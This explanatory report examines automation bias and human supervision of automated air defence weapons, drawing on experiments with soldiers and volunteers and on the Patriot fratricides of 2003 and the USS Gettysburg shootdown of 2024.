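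This small study had no comparison group, and the reported gains are the soldiers' own opinions. It did not measure whether they later made better decisions at a real console. It does suggest that soldiers can practise awkward decisions cheaply and without a classified simulator. The researchers offered the program as a supplement to normal training and gave copies to the school, the SPEAR team and several units.

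### Ten weeks for Ukrainian crews

In January 2023 about 65 Ukrainian soldiers began a shortened Patriot course at Fort Sill in Oklahoma. They finished in late March, after roughly ten weeks, then did further training in Europe before the first systems reached Ukraine in April. The American operators' course described by Graves and colleagues takes twice as long as the Fort Sill part. US officers said the Ukrainians learned quickly because they already had air defence experience. On 4 May a Ukrainian crew shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile, and the Pentagon confirmed the interception a few days later.

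The result shows that experienced air defenders can learn to run Patriot, and hit a difficult target with it, much faster than the Army trains its beginners. It is weaker evidence of their skill at supervisory control, because a ballistic missile is much harder to mistake for a friendly aircraft than an enemy jet is. To judge whether ten weeks is enough for this harder part of the job, outsiders would need to know how often the crews correctly held their fire when Ukrainian aircraft were nearby, and an army at war has little reason to publish that.

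The comparison with American crews is also uneven because the Ukrainians went straight from the course into regular combat. A crew that stays at the same console through months of attacks gets the long practice that, according to Hawley, US Army operators don't get because of the Army's personnel system. Some of the short course's apparent success may come from what the soldiers learned afterwards.

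## What do experiments show about people supervising automated systems?

Controlled experiments can test the effects of training, software and staffing one at a time, which the Army's field studies of Patriot crews could not do. The experiments show that people are poor at watching for rare faults and often accept wrong advice they cannot check. Recent experiments with military volunteers are more encouraging, but the volunteers' task was to label a target or approve a shot, not to stop one within a few seconds.

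### Long watches and reliable machines

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully watch a screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had men watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The task was duller than most air defence shifts and the men worked alone, so the exact rate of decline doesn't apply to a Patriot crew.

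Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even someone who is wide awake. Researchers divide it into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a crew overlooks a drone that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a shot at a friendly jet because the computer has misidentified it as hostile. An operator who fails to stop a mistaken automatic launch combines the two, accepting bad advice by doing nothing.

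People can become worse supervisors as software improves. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people made significantly more errors when supervising constantly accurate automation than when supervising automation whose accuracy varied. Armies still have reason to prefer better software, because it can let fewer errors through overall. If a program mislabels 10 tracks in 1,000 and the crew catches half, five errors get through. If an improved version mislabels one and the crew misses it, only one gets through. But the crew has then added nothing to safety, which weakens the claim that a human supervises the weapon.

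### Who follows wrong advice about a target?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 people online, all playing the part of a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

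When the robot disagreed, participants switched to its answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent of the time online. In the laboratory, their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but their final answers were right in 53.8 per cent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent. Participants switched this often even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Those who were unsure of their first answer were more likely to switch.

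The experiment was almost purely a memory test, because participants had nothing on the screen to check the robot's answer against. The researchers write that the task does not resemble real military target identification, and they did not recruit soldiers. Still, it shows how readily people defer to a machine that appears confident when their own impression is faint.

Kahn and her colleagues used a task that people could check. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The comparison group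 was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

The researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could work out the right answer. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets' result rests on only 20 mistaken switches. The researchers suggest AI education as a possible cause of the difference but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets may have relied less on the advice because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing between two options. The statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that gap.

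The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45 per cent of rounds, a habit known as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 easy rounds should have included advice. The results table contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

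The 2022 data came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey experiment with 9,000 adults. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If that holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. The evidence about the most knowledgeable people is thin, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, although the measure of knowledge also counted experience and familiarity.

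Two experiments from 2026 found no automation bias among military participants. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked Australian officer cadets to guard colleagues with a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips in which a person approached or walked past, then produced a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had correct labels imitating those of AI software, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of 54 cadets. The researchers then blurred the footage to make the labels more useful, tested 27 other cadets and got the same result.

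The wrong labels did not appear to mislead the cadets, but the correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions either. In one set of clear clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was about 94 per cent when the person carried a rifle and 32 per cent when the person carried a camera. The cadets usually shot the person holding a camera, which the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape. The samples were small, so a modest effect of the labels could have gone unnoticed. The cadets had also been briefed on the limits of AI target recognition shortly before they started, which may have made them more sceptical than a tired gunner would be.

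Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), according to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and asked participants whether to approve strikes. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved more strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

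Approval rates are an indirect measure of supervision because they can show that soldiers are warier of strikes proposed by a machine, but not whether soldiers can tell good proposals from bad ones. A reviewer who rejected one in five AI proposals at random would look cautious in such a study but would be useless as a check.

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks differ in how much a person can verify. Holbrook's participants could rely only on a fading memory, and most deferred to the machine. The cadets at West Point could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and the Australians could watch the person on the screen. A Patriot operator can see a symbol, a speed, a height and perhaps that an identification code is missing, but cannot see the aircraft itself. That is closer to Holbrook's task, unless the crew has time to ask other units what they see.

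### Consent before firing, or a veto after the countdown starts

Patriot's semi-automatic mode waits for an operator's approval before firing, which engineers would call management by consent. Its automatic mode fires unless an operator vetoes, which they would call management by exception. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution.

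None of the recent experiments with target recommendations gave participants a weapon that would fire unless they intervened. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission. The evidence on vetoes is older and comes from simulators. In one study of operators who each managed several uncrewed aircraft, those whose software acted unless overruled showed signs of automation bias. A test of a rough prototype for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight also pointed to automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. The participants were not trained crews defending a real base, and the findings are stronger evidence that automation bias exists than of how large it is.

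An example with invented numbers shows why a veto might catch so few errors. Suppose that over a long campaign the software proposes 1,000 shots, 995 at real attackers and five at friendly aircraft it has mislabelled. The crew has ten seconds for each shot.

- The operator is attending to the right track 90 per cent of the time.
- An attentive operator doubts a wrong label 30 per cent of the time, because nearly every earlier label was right. Holbrook's participants held out against the robot slightly more often than that, but they had already formed their own view.
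- Ten seconds are enough to turn a doubt into a veto half the time.

A veto saves a friendly aircraft only if all three things go well, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5 per cent. On average, the crew therefore saves fewer than one of the five. Unlimited time would raise the chance only to 27 per cent, because errors would still be rare and the operator would still seldom doubt the label.

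Under consent, the crew fires only if the operator is attentive and has no doubts. That happens with 63 per cent of the friendly aircraft (0.9 × 0.7), and the other 37 per cent are safe. But the crew also fails to fire at any real attacker that nobody notices in time. The table assumes that an attentive operator wrongly refuses one real target in a hundred under consent, and that the same share is wrongly vetoed in the other design.

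| Average result over 1,000 proposed shots | Veto | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft saved, out of 5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Friendly aircraft saved if the operator doubts 80 per cent of wrong labels | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Real attackers the crew does not fire at, out of 995 | 10 | 108 |

With these numbers, requiring consent saves about one more friendly aircraft than allowing a veto, but leaves nearly a hundred more attackers unopposed. A commander facing a missile salvo would reasonably choose the veto. A commander worried mainly about a few aircraft, most of them probably friendly, would have a very different mix of targets and should redo the calculation.

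Better training saves twice as many additional aircraft when operators must consent to each engagement as when they can only veto it, because under a veto a skilled operator who spots the error still runs out of time in half the cases. A service that relies on a ten-second veto therefore cannot expect training alone to make up for the short time limit.

The example also suggests why operators hesitate to veto. The crew vetoes about ten shots at real attackers for every 0.7 shots at friendly aircraft, so roughly 15 out of 16 vetoes are mistakes. An operator reprimanded for several of these mistakes will probably be slower to veto the next time, when the aircraft may be friendly.

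### From volunteers to trained crews

Students and online volunteers are probably worse at the task than a certified crew, which makes them more dependent on advice. The gap between the West Point cadets and the civilians is some evidence for this. A trained crew also works as a team, so a second soldier may question a label that the first has accepted.

Other differences from real operations make the experimental results too optimistic. In the studies by Holbrook and Kahn, the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had plenty of reason to be suspicious. Fielded air defence systems are right far more often, and the 2016 review suggests that this makes people less careful. The West Point survey also took a median of only 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither could show how people perform hours into a night shift.

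Rank matters too, because officer cadets are easy to recruit for experiments but many console operators are enlisted soldiers. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. They also point out that a headquarters can cause the same errors by ordering its staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. An experiment on individuals would miss this cause, because an operator who follows such an order is not showing a personal bias.

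### What reduces the errors?

None of these recent experiments trained some weapon operators and not others, then compared how many wrong labels each group caught, so the evidence on remedies is indirect.

Information about how well a system has been tested seems to help people who know how to use that information. The West Point cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. This supports giving crews the error rates from testing, preferably for the kinds of aircraft and conditions they expect to meet.

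Explanations are less reliable. More detail made the Israeli participants as willing to approve strikes supported by AI as strikes supported by human intelligence, which is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations were sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users examine the output and verify it independently. An air defence console could do this by showing the aircraft's route and identification replies before the computer's label.

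Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But they may not be enough, since participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study committed to an answer before hearing from the robot and still reversed most of the answers it disputed. A pause helps when there is something to check during it, and a crew with ten seconds to veto does not have time for one.

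Returning to manual control may not undo the damage either. In the last of the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistakes after the researchers took it away. The volunteers did a simple classification task, but if air defence crews behave the same way, those who have spent months with software that mislabels a certain kind of aircraft may go on mislabelling it by hand, and would need retraining on that specific error.

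## What went wrong when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a computer gave Patriot crews a wrong label and they had little to check it against, much as happened to some volunteers in the experiments on automation bias. In under two weeks, Patriot missiles destroyed a British jet and an American one, killing all three people aboard them. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of another American jet fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

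Patriot batteries were used in this war to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that they had no air defence role, although crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so any jet a crew saw belonged to the coalition. In both shootdowns, the crews thought they were firing at a missile.

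### A Tornado descending towards its base

The British jet was a Tornado bomber with a pilot and a navigator, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in the official record). The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), describes the descent as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives.

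That dive matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification query but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The battery's crew therefore decided to fire without an order from above. The Ministry of Defence did not publish the firing mode, but the Defense Science Board described the usual way of operating Patriot in the war as "largely automatic". Even if the crew had to press a button to fire, they did so on the basis of the computer's output.

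The British inquiry concluded that the navigator had not disabled the transponder, deliberately or by accident, and that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. Early rumours had blamed the dead airmen, with some press accounts claiming that they had failed to switch the transponder on.

### An F-16 whose pilot fired first

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and disabled the battery without injuring anyone. Shortly before this, a Patriot crew had mistaken a Tornado for a missile of this type.

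According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the radar had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile, and the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover. If that is right, nobody was at the console to veto a launch, and only the pilot's reaction prevented another shootdown. The Defense Science Board's public summary confirms only that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. The claim that the crew was absent rests on the press account, and no figure is public for how long either side had to react.

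### An F/A-18 and a missile that may not have existed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so they had crews put their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could then select a target and prepare to fire, but no missile would launch until someone made a launcher ready.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot crew reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their battalion's command post, where the staff also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another crew, closer to the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded it was heading for them. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that each report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's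 *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station, adds details from unnamed sources. One battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. Soldiers could have called up data showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Riggs had been embedded with that battery earlier in the war but had left before this incident. He reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which makes his account hard to verify.

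Accounts of the decision to fire differ. Central Command found that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that crews should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources describe the same order and effect. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but it did not publish which ones.

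It is also unclear what the crews saw. Central Command concluded that they had mistaken White's jet for a missile, and Hawley wrote much the same in Armed Forces Journal in 2011. In 2017 he said instead that radar interference had created a track with no real object behind it. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the target. It searched for a ballistic missile, found none and hit the F/A-18 instead.

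Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, had a theory that could partly reconcile the two versions. He suggested that batteries placed close together had picked up each other's radar signals, and that the software had linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft nearby, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

Tighter criteria might have saved White if the computer had mislabelled his jet, but they would have done little if interference had produced a track that looked exactly like a missile. In that case the interceptor hit a different object from the one the tactical director and the crews had judged, so even a careful decision about the track would not have protected his jet.

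The Army's board of inquiry thought that, after the launch, the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement. Hawley dismisses this as hindsight. No public source gives how many seconds the director had, but another crew's experience shows that extra time could help. Riggs reports that about 100 miles to the south, a battery's screen changed the other F/A-18's label from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the aircraft's flight data and did not fire.

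### Five safeguards that failed

Patriot's programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so a diving jet could fit them. The British inquiry wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, but such criteria could let an unfamiliar missile through. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed.

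The inquiry found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabeled. In effect, they let crews fire on the basis of the computer's label. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, argued that if crews could not tell an aircraft from a missile, they needed much more restrictive rules. Such a rule might have told crews to consider what could have launched an apparent anti-radiation missile, since aircraft usually launch them. But so early in the war, no crew could be sure that Iraq's jets would stay on the ground.

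Coalition aircraft identified themselves with two codes, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The Tornado did not answer the Mode 4 query, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The cockpit warning did not always show this fault, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for a failed transponder. The battery could not check Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

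The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in that mode, and there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during its mission. The power failure may have disabled its transponder completely.

Mode 4 was widely unreliable, not just on this aircraft. The Defense Science Board said it "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had built the support needed to fix it. According to an Army briefing on lessons from the war, reported by Government Executive, one reason was that transponders in earlier exercises received so many queries that they became overloaded.

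The battery that shot down the Tornado was working alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no data link to show the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. But communication between units did not prevent White's death, as two batteries and a command post were in contact that night and shared the same mistake.

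The crew that fired on the Tornado had completed their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. False tracks were hard to practise anyway. In Kuwait, Riggs watched a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, tell soldiers that he could not make the system reproduce false tracks. The Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the sky.

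McCarthy followed the Tornado case up the chain of command and found a missed safeguard at every level.

| Level | Missed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Relied on one identification code and on broad missile criteria |
| Patriot battalion | Let the battery work without Mode 1 codes and did not tell it to narrow the criteria, although the radio relay could have carried that instruction |
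| Royal Air Force wing | Checked only Mode 4 on the ground, and did not check the aircraft's replies in flight |
| Land headquarters | Did not warn batteries that friendly aircraft were close by |
| Air headquarters | Set approach procedures that ignored where the batteries stood |
| Combined headquarters | Had inadequate policies for checking codes and for keeping aircraft and batteries apart |

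McCarthy relied on the British and Defense Science Board summaries for the accident itself, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. His account of what headquarters knew is partly inference. His main contribution is showing that many people who never saw the radar screen could have prevented the launch. For example, liaison officers were already working in both the land and air headquarters, but the approach route still took the Tornado within range of the battery.

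### What does the 18 per cent figure count?

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (about 18 per cent) against friendly jets. The F-16 incident is not counted because the battery never fired. Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, called the 18 per cent rate unacceptable and said it had prompted the Army's review of crew performance.

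The error rate differed between the two kinds of target. Crews or their software treated ten objects as ballistic missiles, and were wrong about one. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

The figure is the share of Patriot's targets that were friendly, so it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy launches. If crews had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 per cent, but Patriot would have been no safer for pilots. Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 out of 11 runs from roughly 2 to 52 per cent.

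The risk to pilots looks much smaller, since Patriots shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500. That rate is rough, because many of those flights may never have come near a battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, an error that happens once in a million observations can still kill someone within a month.

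### What changed, and did the changes last?

If Hawley's account is right, the first change, putting launchers on standby, helped cause White's death, because the tactical director either did not know or forgot that readying a launcher would fire it.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage targets, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this put Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. The rule was never tested, because no more ballistic missiles came. *Fact*, a National Interest article on pilots' fear of Patriot, reports that US commanders also barred crews from using the launchers' fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted code.

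The Army later replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe. Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so preparing a launcher is no longer enough to fire a missile. The Army also increased oversight of the decisions that lead to a shot. Its briefing on lessons from the war recommended manual operation and urged commanders not to let batteries operate cut off from their headquarters.

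In Britain, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that a controller check every aircraft's identification reply after take-off, and that engineers change the Tornado's cockpit warning to show every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. These measures address the transponder failure that the airmen could not see, without relying on a Patriot crew to question what its screen shows.

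The evidence is mixed on whether the American changes lasted. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's shots in 2017. But Riggs's sources said false tracks continued in exercises at Fort Bliss in the months after the war, and Hawley saw crews repeat the old mistakes in later tests. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says air defenders were still passing on the lessons of the Tornado shootdown nearly 20 years later, but it is a lobby group, and crews who know the story could still miss the next wrong label.

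The limits on automatic mode are the hardest to trace. The Army's published categories of air defence rules do not include firing mode, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wartime ban became a lasting rule, remains in force through classified orders or lapsed.

### Faulty automation or misuse by the Army?

One argument for blaming the automation is that the computer mislabelled the jets in both shootdowns. According to Hawley, automatic mode also turned an order to prepare into a launch. Coyle thought the software was Patriot's main weakness and doubted that Raytheon fully understood it. Postol added that the interceptors made large course corrections to reach the jets both times, which suggested that their homing was faulty too.

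Another explanation is that the Army used a system built for one kind of war in another. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but crews in Iraq faced nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights. Warnings also went unheeded. According to an Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs saw a Raytheon employee burst into a command post in Kuwait shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told him they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

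The Tornado case favours the second reading. The crew apparently decided to fire and had a minute to make that decision, so requiring human approval would probably have changed little. A different approach route, a working data link or a stricter self-defence rule could each have prevented the launch, and commanders were responsible for all three. This fits the argument of CNA (2018), a US military research organisation, that human control of the trigger pull alone is too narrow a safeguard.

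It is less clear whether semi-automatic mode would have saved White. It would have required one more approval, which might have given the crew enough time to check the track's speed. But with two batteries and the command post all reporting a missile, the crew might well have approved the shot.

The next day, fifteen ballistic missiles reportedly appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had seen itself as the target, and it had lost contact with its battalion. The crew had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The software was presumably the same as on the night White died, so the crew's distrust made the difference, which supports the view that the Army had taught its soldiers to rely on Patriot too much. Yet a crew that ignores fifteen missiles on its screen would also ignore a real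 salvo. Better training and stricter rules can make soldiers more careful, but soldiers still cannot know which tracks are real if the system keeps displaying false ones.

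## Does a human firing decision prevent mistaken shootdowns?

People ordered or fired the shot in several of the worst mistaken shootdowns on record. In 1988 the captain of a US cruiser ordered missiles fired at an Iranian airliner. The Patriot crew that destroyed a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and apparently chose to launch. An Iranian missile operator shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and in 2024 the captain of another US cruiser fired at two American jets. Having a person decide each shot is therefore not enough to prevent these mistakes, and the official inquiries largely explain what that person lacked each time.

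### USS Gettysburg's night in the Red Sea

The most detailed recent record of a mistaken shootdown concerns USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with the Aegis system. In December 2024 it was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group backed by Iran, were firing missiles and drones at ships. A year later the Navy published its 152-page report, much of it blacked out, along with three other investigations of the carrier's deployment (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

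Air Force Times gives the main events in universal time, which puts the shooting late on 21 December. It was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

- Around 17:00 the Truman launched air strikes on Houthi targets.
- From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, Link 16 was down. Ships and aircraft use this radio network to share their positions.
- The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, so commanders switched more of the strike jets to defending the ships.
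- At 23:25 Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet returning to the carrier. The cruiser's crew had taken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.
- Within about a minute, the ship fired another SM-2 at a second Super Hornet.
- Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

The strike group faced a real threat. Around the time of the incident, it shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

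The two aviators in the first jet, who had been refuelling other aircraft, watched the missile rise and assumed it was chasing a drone they had been looking for. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and it hit the empty jet. The second crew switched on their afterburner. The missile fired at them passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet after they saw its motor burn out. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. A Navy helicopter commander who saw a missile overhead told investigators there had been no warning before the shot, according to Business Insider.

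### Why friendly jets looked like missiles

The cruiser's identification equipment should have shown that the jets were friendly, but it had been failing on and off for weeks. It sometimes showed old replies, failed to display replies in Mode 5 (the current encrypted code) or did not match a reply to the right track, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Sailors had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command. A new team had just taken over the watch and did not know about them, so its members saw two unknown contacts, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

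Other sources of information were weak at the time. The crew had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but it also lists the identification and radar faults. The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, includes the deficient equipment among the circumstances behind the captain's decision.

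Gettysburg had no part in planning the night's strikes. The team in its combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, did not understand when the jets would return or by what route. The carrier's air wing had written an air defence plan, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it. Gettysburg's captain was surprised to learn that strike jets had switched to defensive patrols, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

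The ship and the air wing had also practised little together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it three days before the shooting. A planned ten-day exercise for the whole group shrank to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the watch team did not know about the fault. Suppose 20 friendly jets fly home on a night when two cruise missiles also arrive, and a missile never returns a friendly code. If the identification equipment misses one jet in a hundred, an average of 0.2 jets and two missiles will lack a code, so a contact without a code is a missile about 91 per cent of the time. If the equipment misses half the jets, ten jets and two missiles lack a code, and the figure falls to 17 per cent. The symbol on the screen looks the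 same in both cases, so a captain who believes that the equipment works will see a near-certain attack when the contact is probably a friendly jet.

### Who could have stopped the shots

Gettysburg's captain decided to fire. The cruiser was also the strike group's air defence command, so a ship whose identification equipment had failed was coordinating the defence of all the others.

The Navy lets a subordinate commander in this position act without asking, while the admiral's staff watches and can cancel the order, an arrangement officers call command by negation. The staff could therefore veto the captain's decisions, much as an operator can veto an automatic launcher's, but they were slow to do so.

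The staff first saw signs of trouble at 23:25, when its lawyer noticed that a supposed cruise missile had the blue marking of a friendly aircraft. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire, but for almost five minutes the watch officer did not order the ship to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement. TWZ writes that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. An immediate order might have spared the second jet, and a later one could still have mattered because the ship had targeted a third.

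The investigators also blamed the admiral. He should have stepped in before the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told the outlet that senior officers must override a subordinate's order that could be wrong or dangerous.

The investigators found that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They therefore rejected lack of time as an explanation, though air defence crews often give it as the reason for mistakes. The sailors lacked what the Navy calls "forceful backup", in which a junior sailor who sees an error keeps objecting until the senior officer responds. Outsiders can't check the finding about time because no public account gives the moment the ship first tracked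 the jets.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at multiple levels could have prevented it. They found he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that people throughout the chain of command relied too much on information from the ship's technology.

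The investigators accepted that some of the earlier decisions that constrained the captain were beyond his control. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. But the investigators also held that the captain could have understood the faulty equipment and the crew's weak skills, and done something about both. By that standard, a commander's responsibility for a shot includes knowing which of the ship's systems are unreliable.

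The Navy has since spent more than 55 million dollars correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. It also found that the identification problem affected other types of warship. Most of this money and effort goes into giving future captains more accurate information, which seems the right priority because a human was already making the decision to fire.

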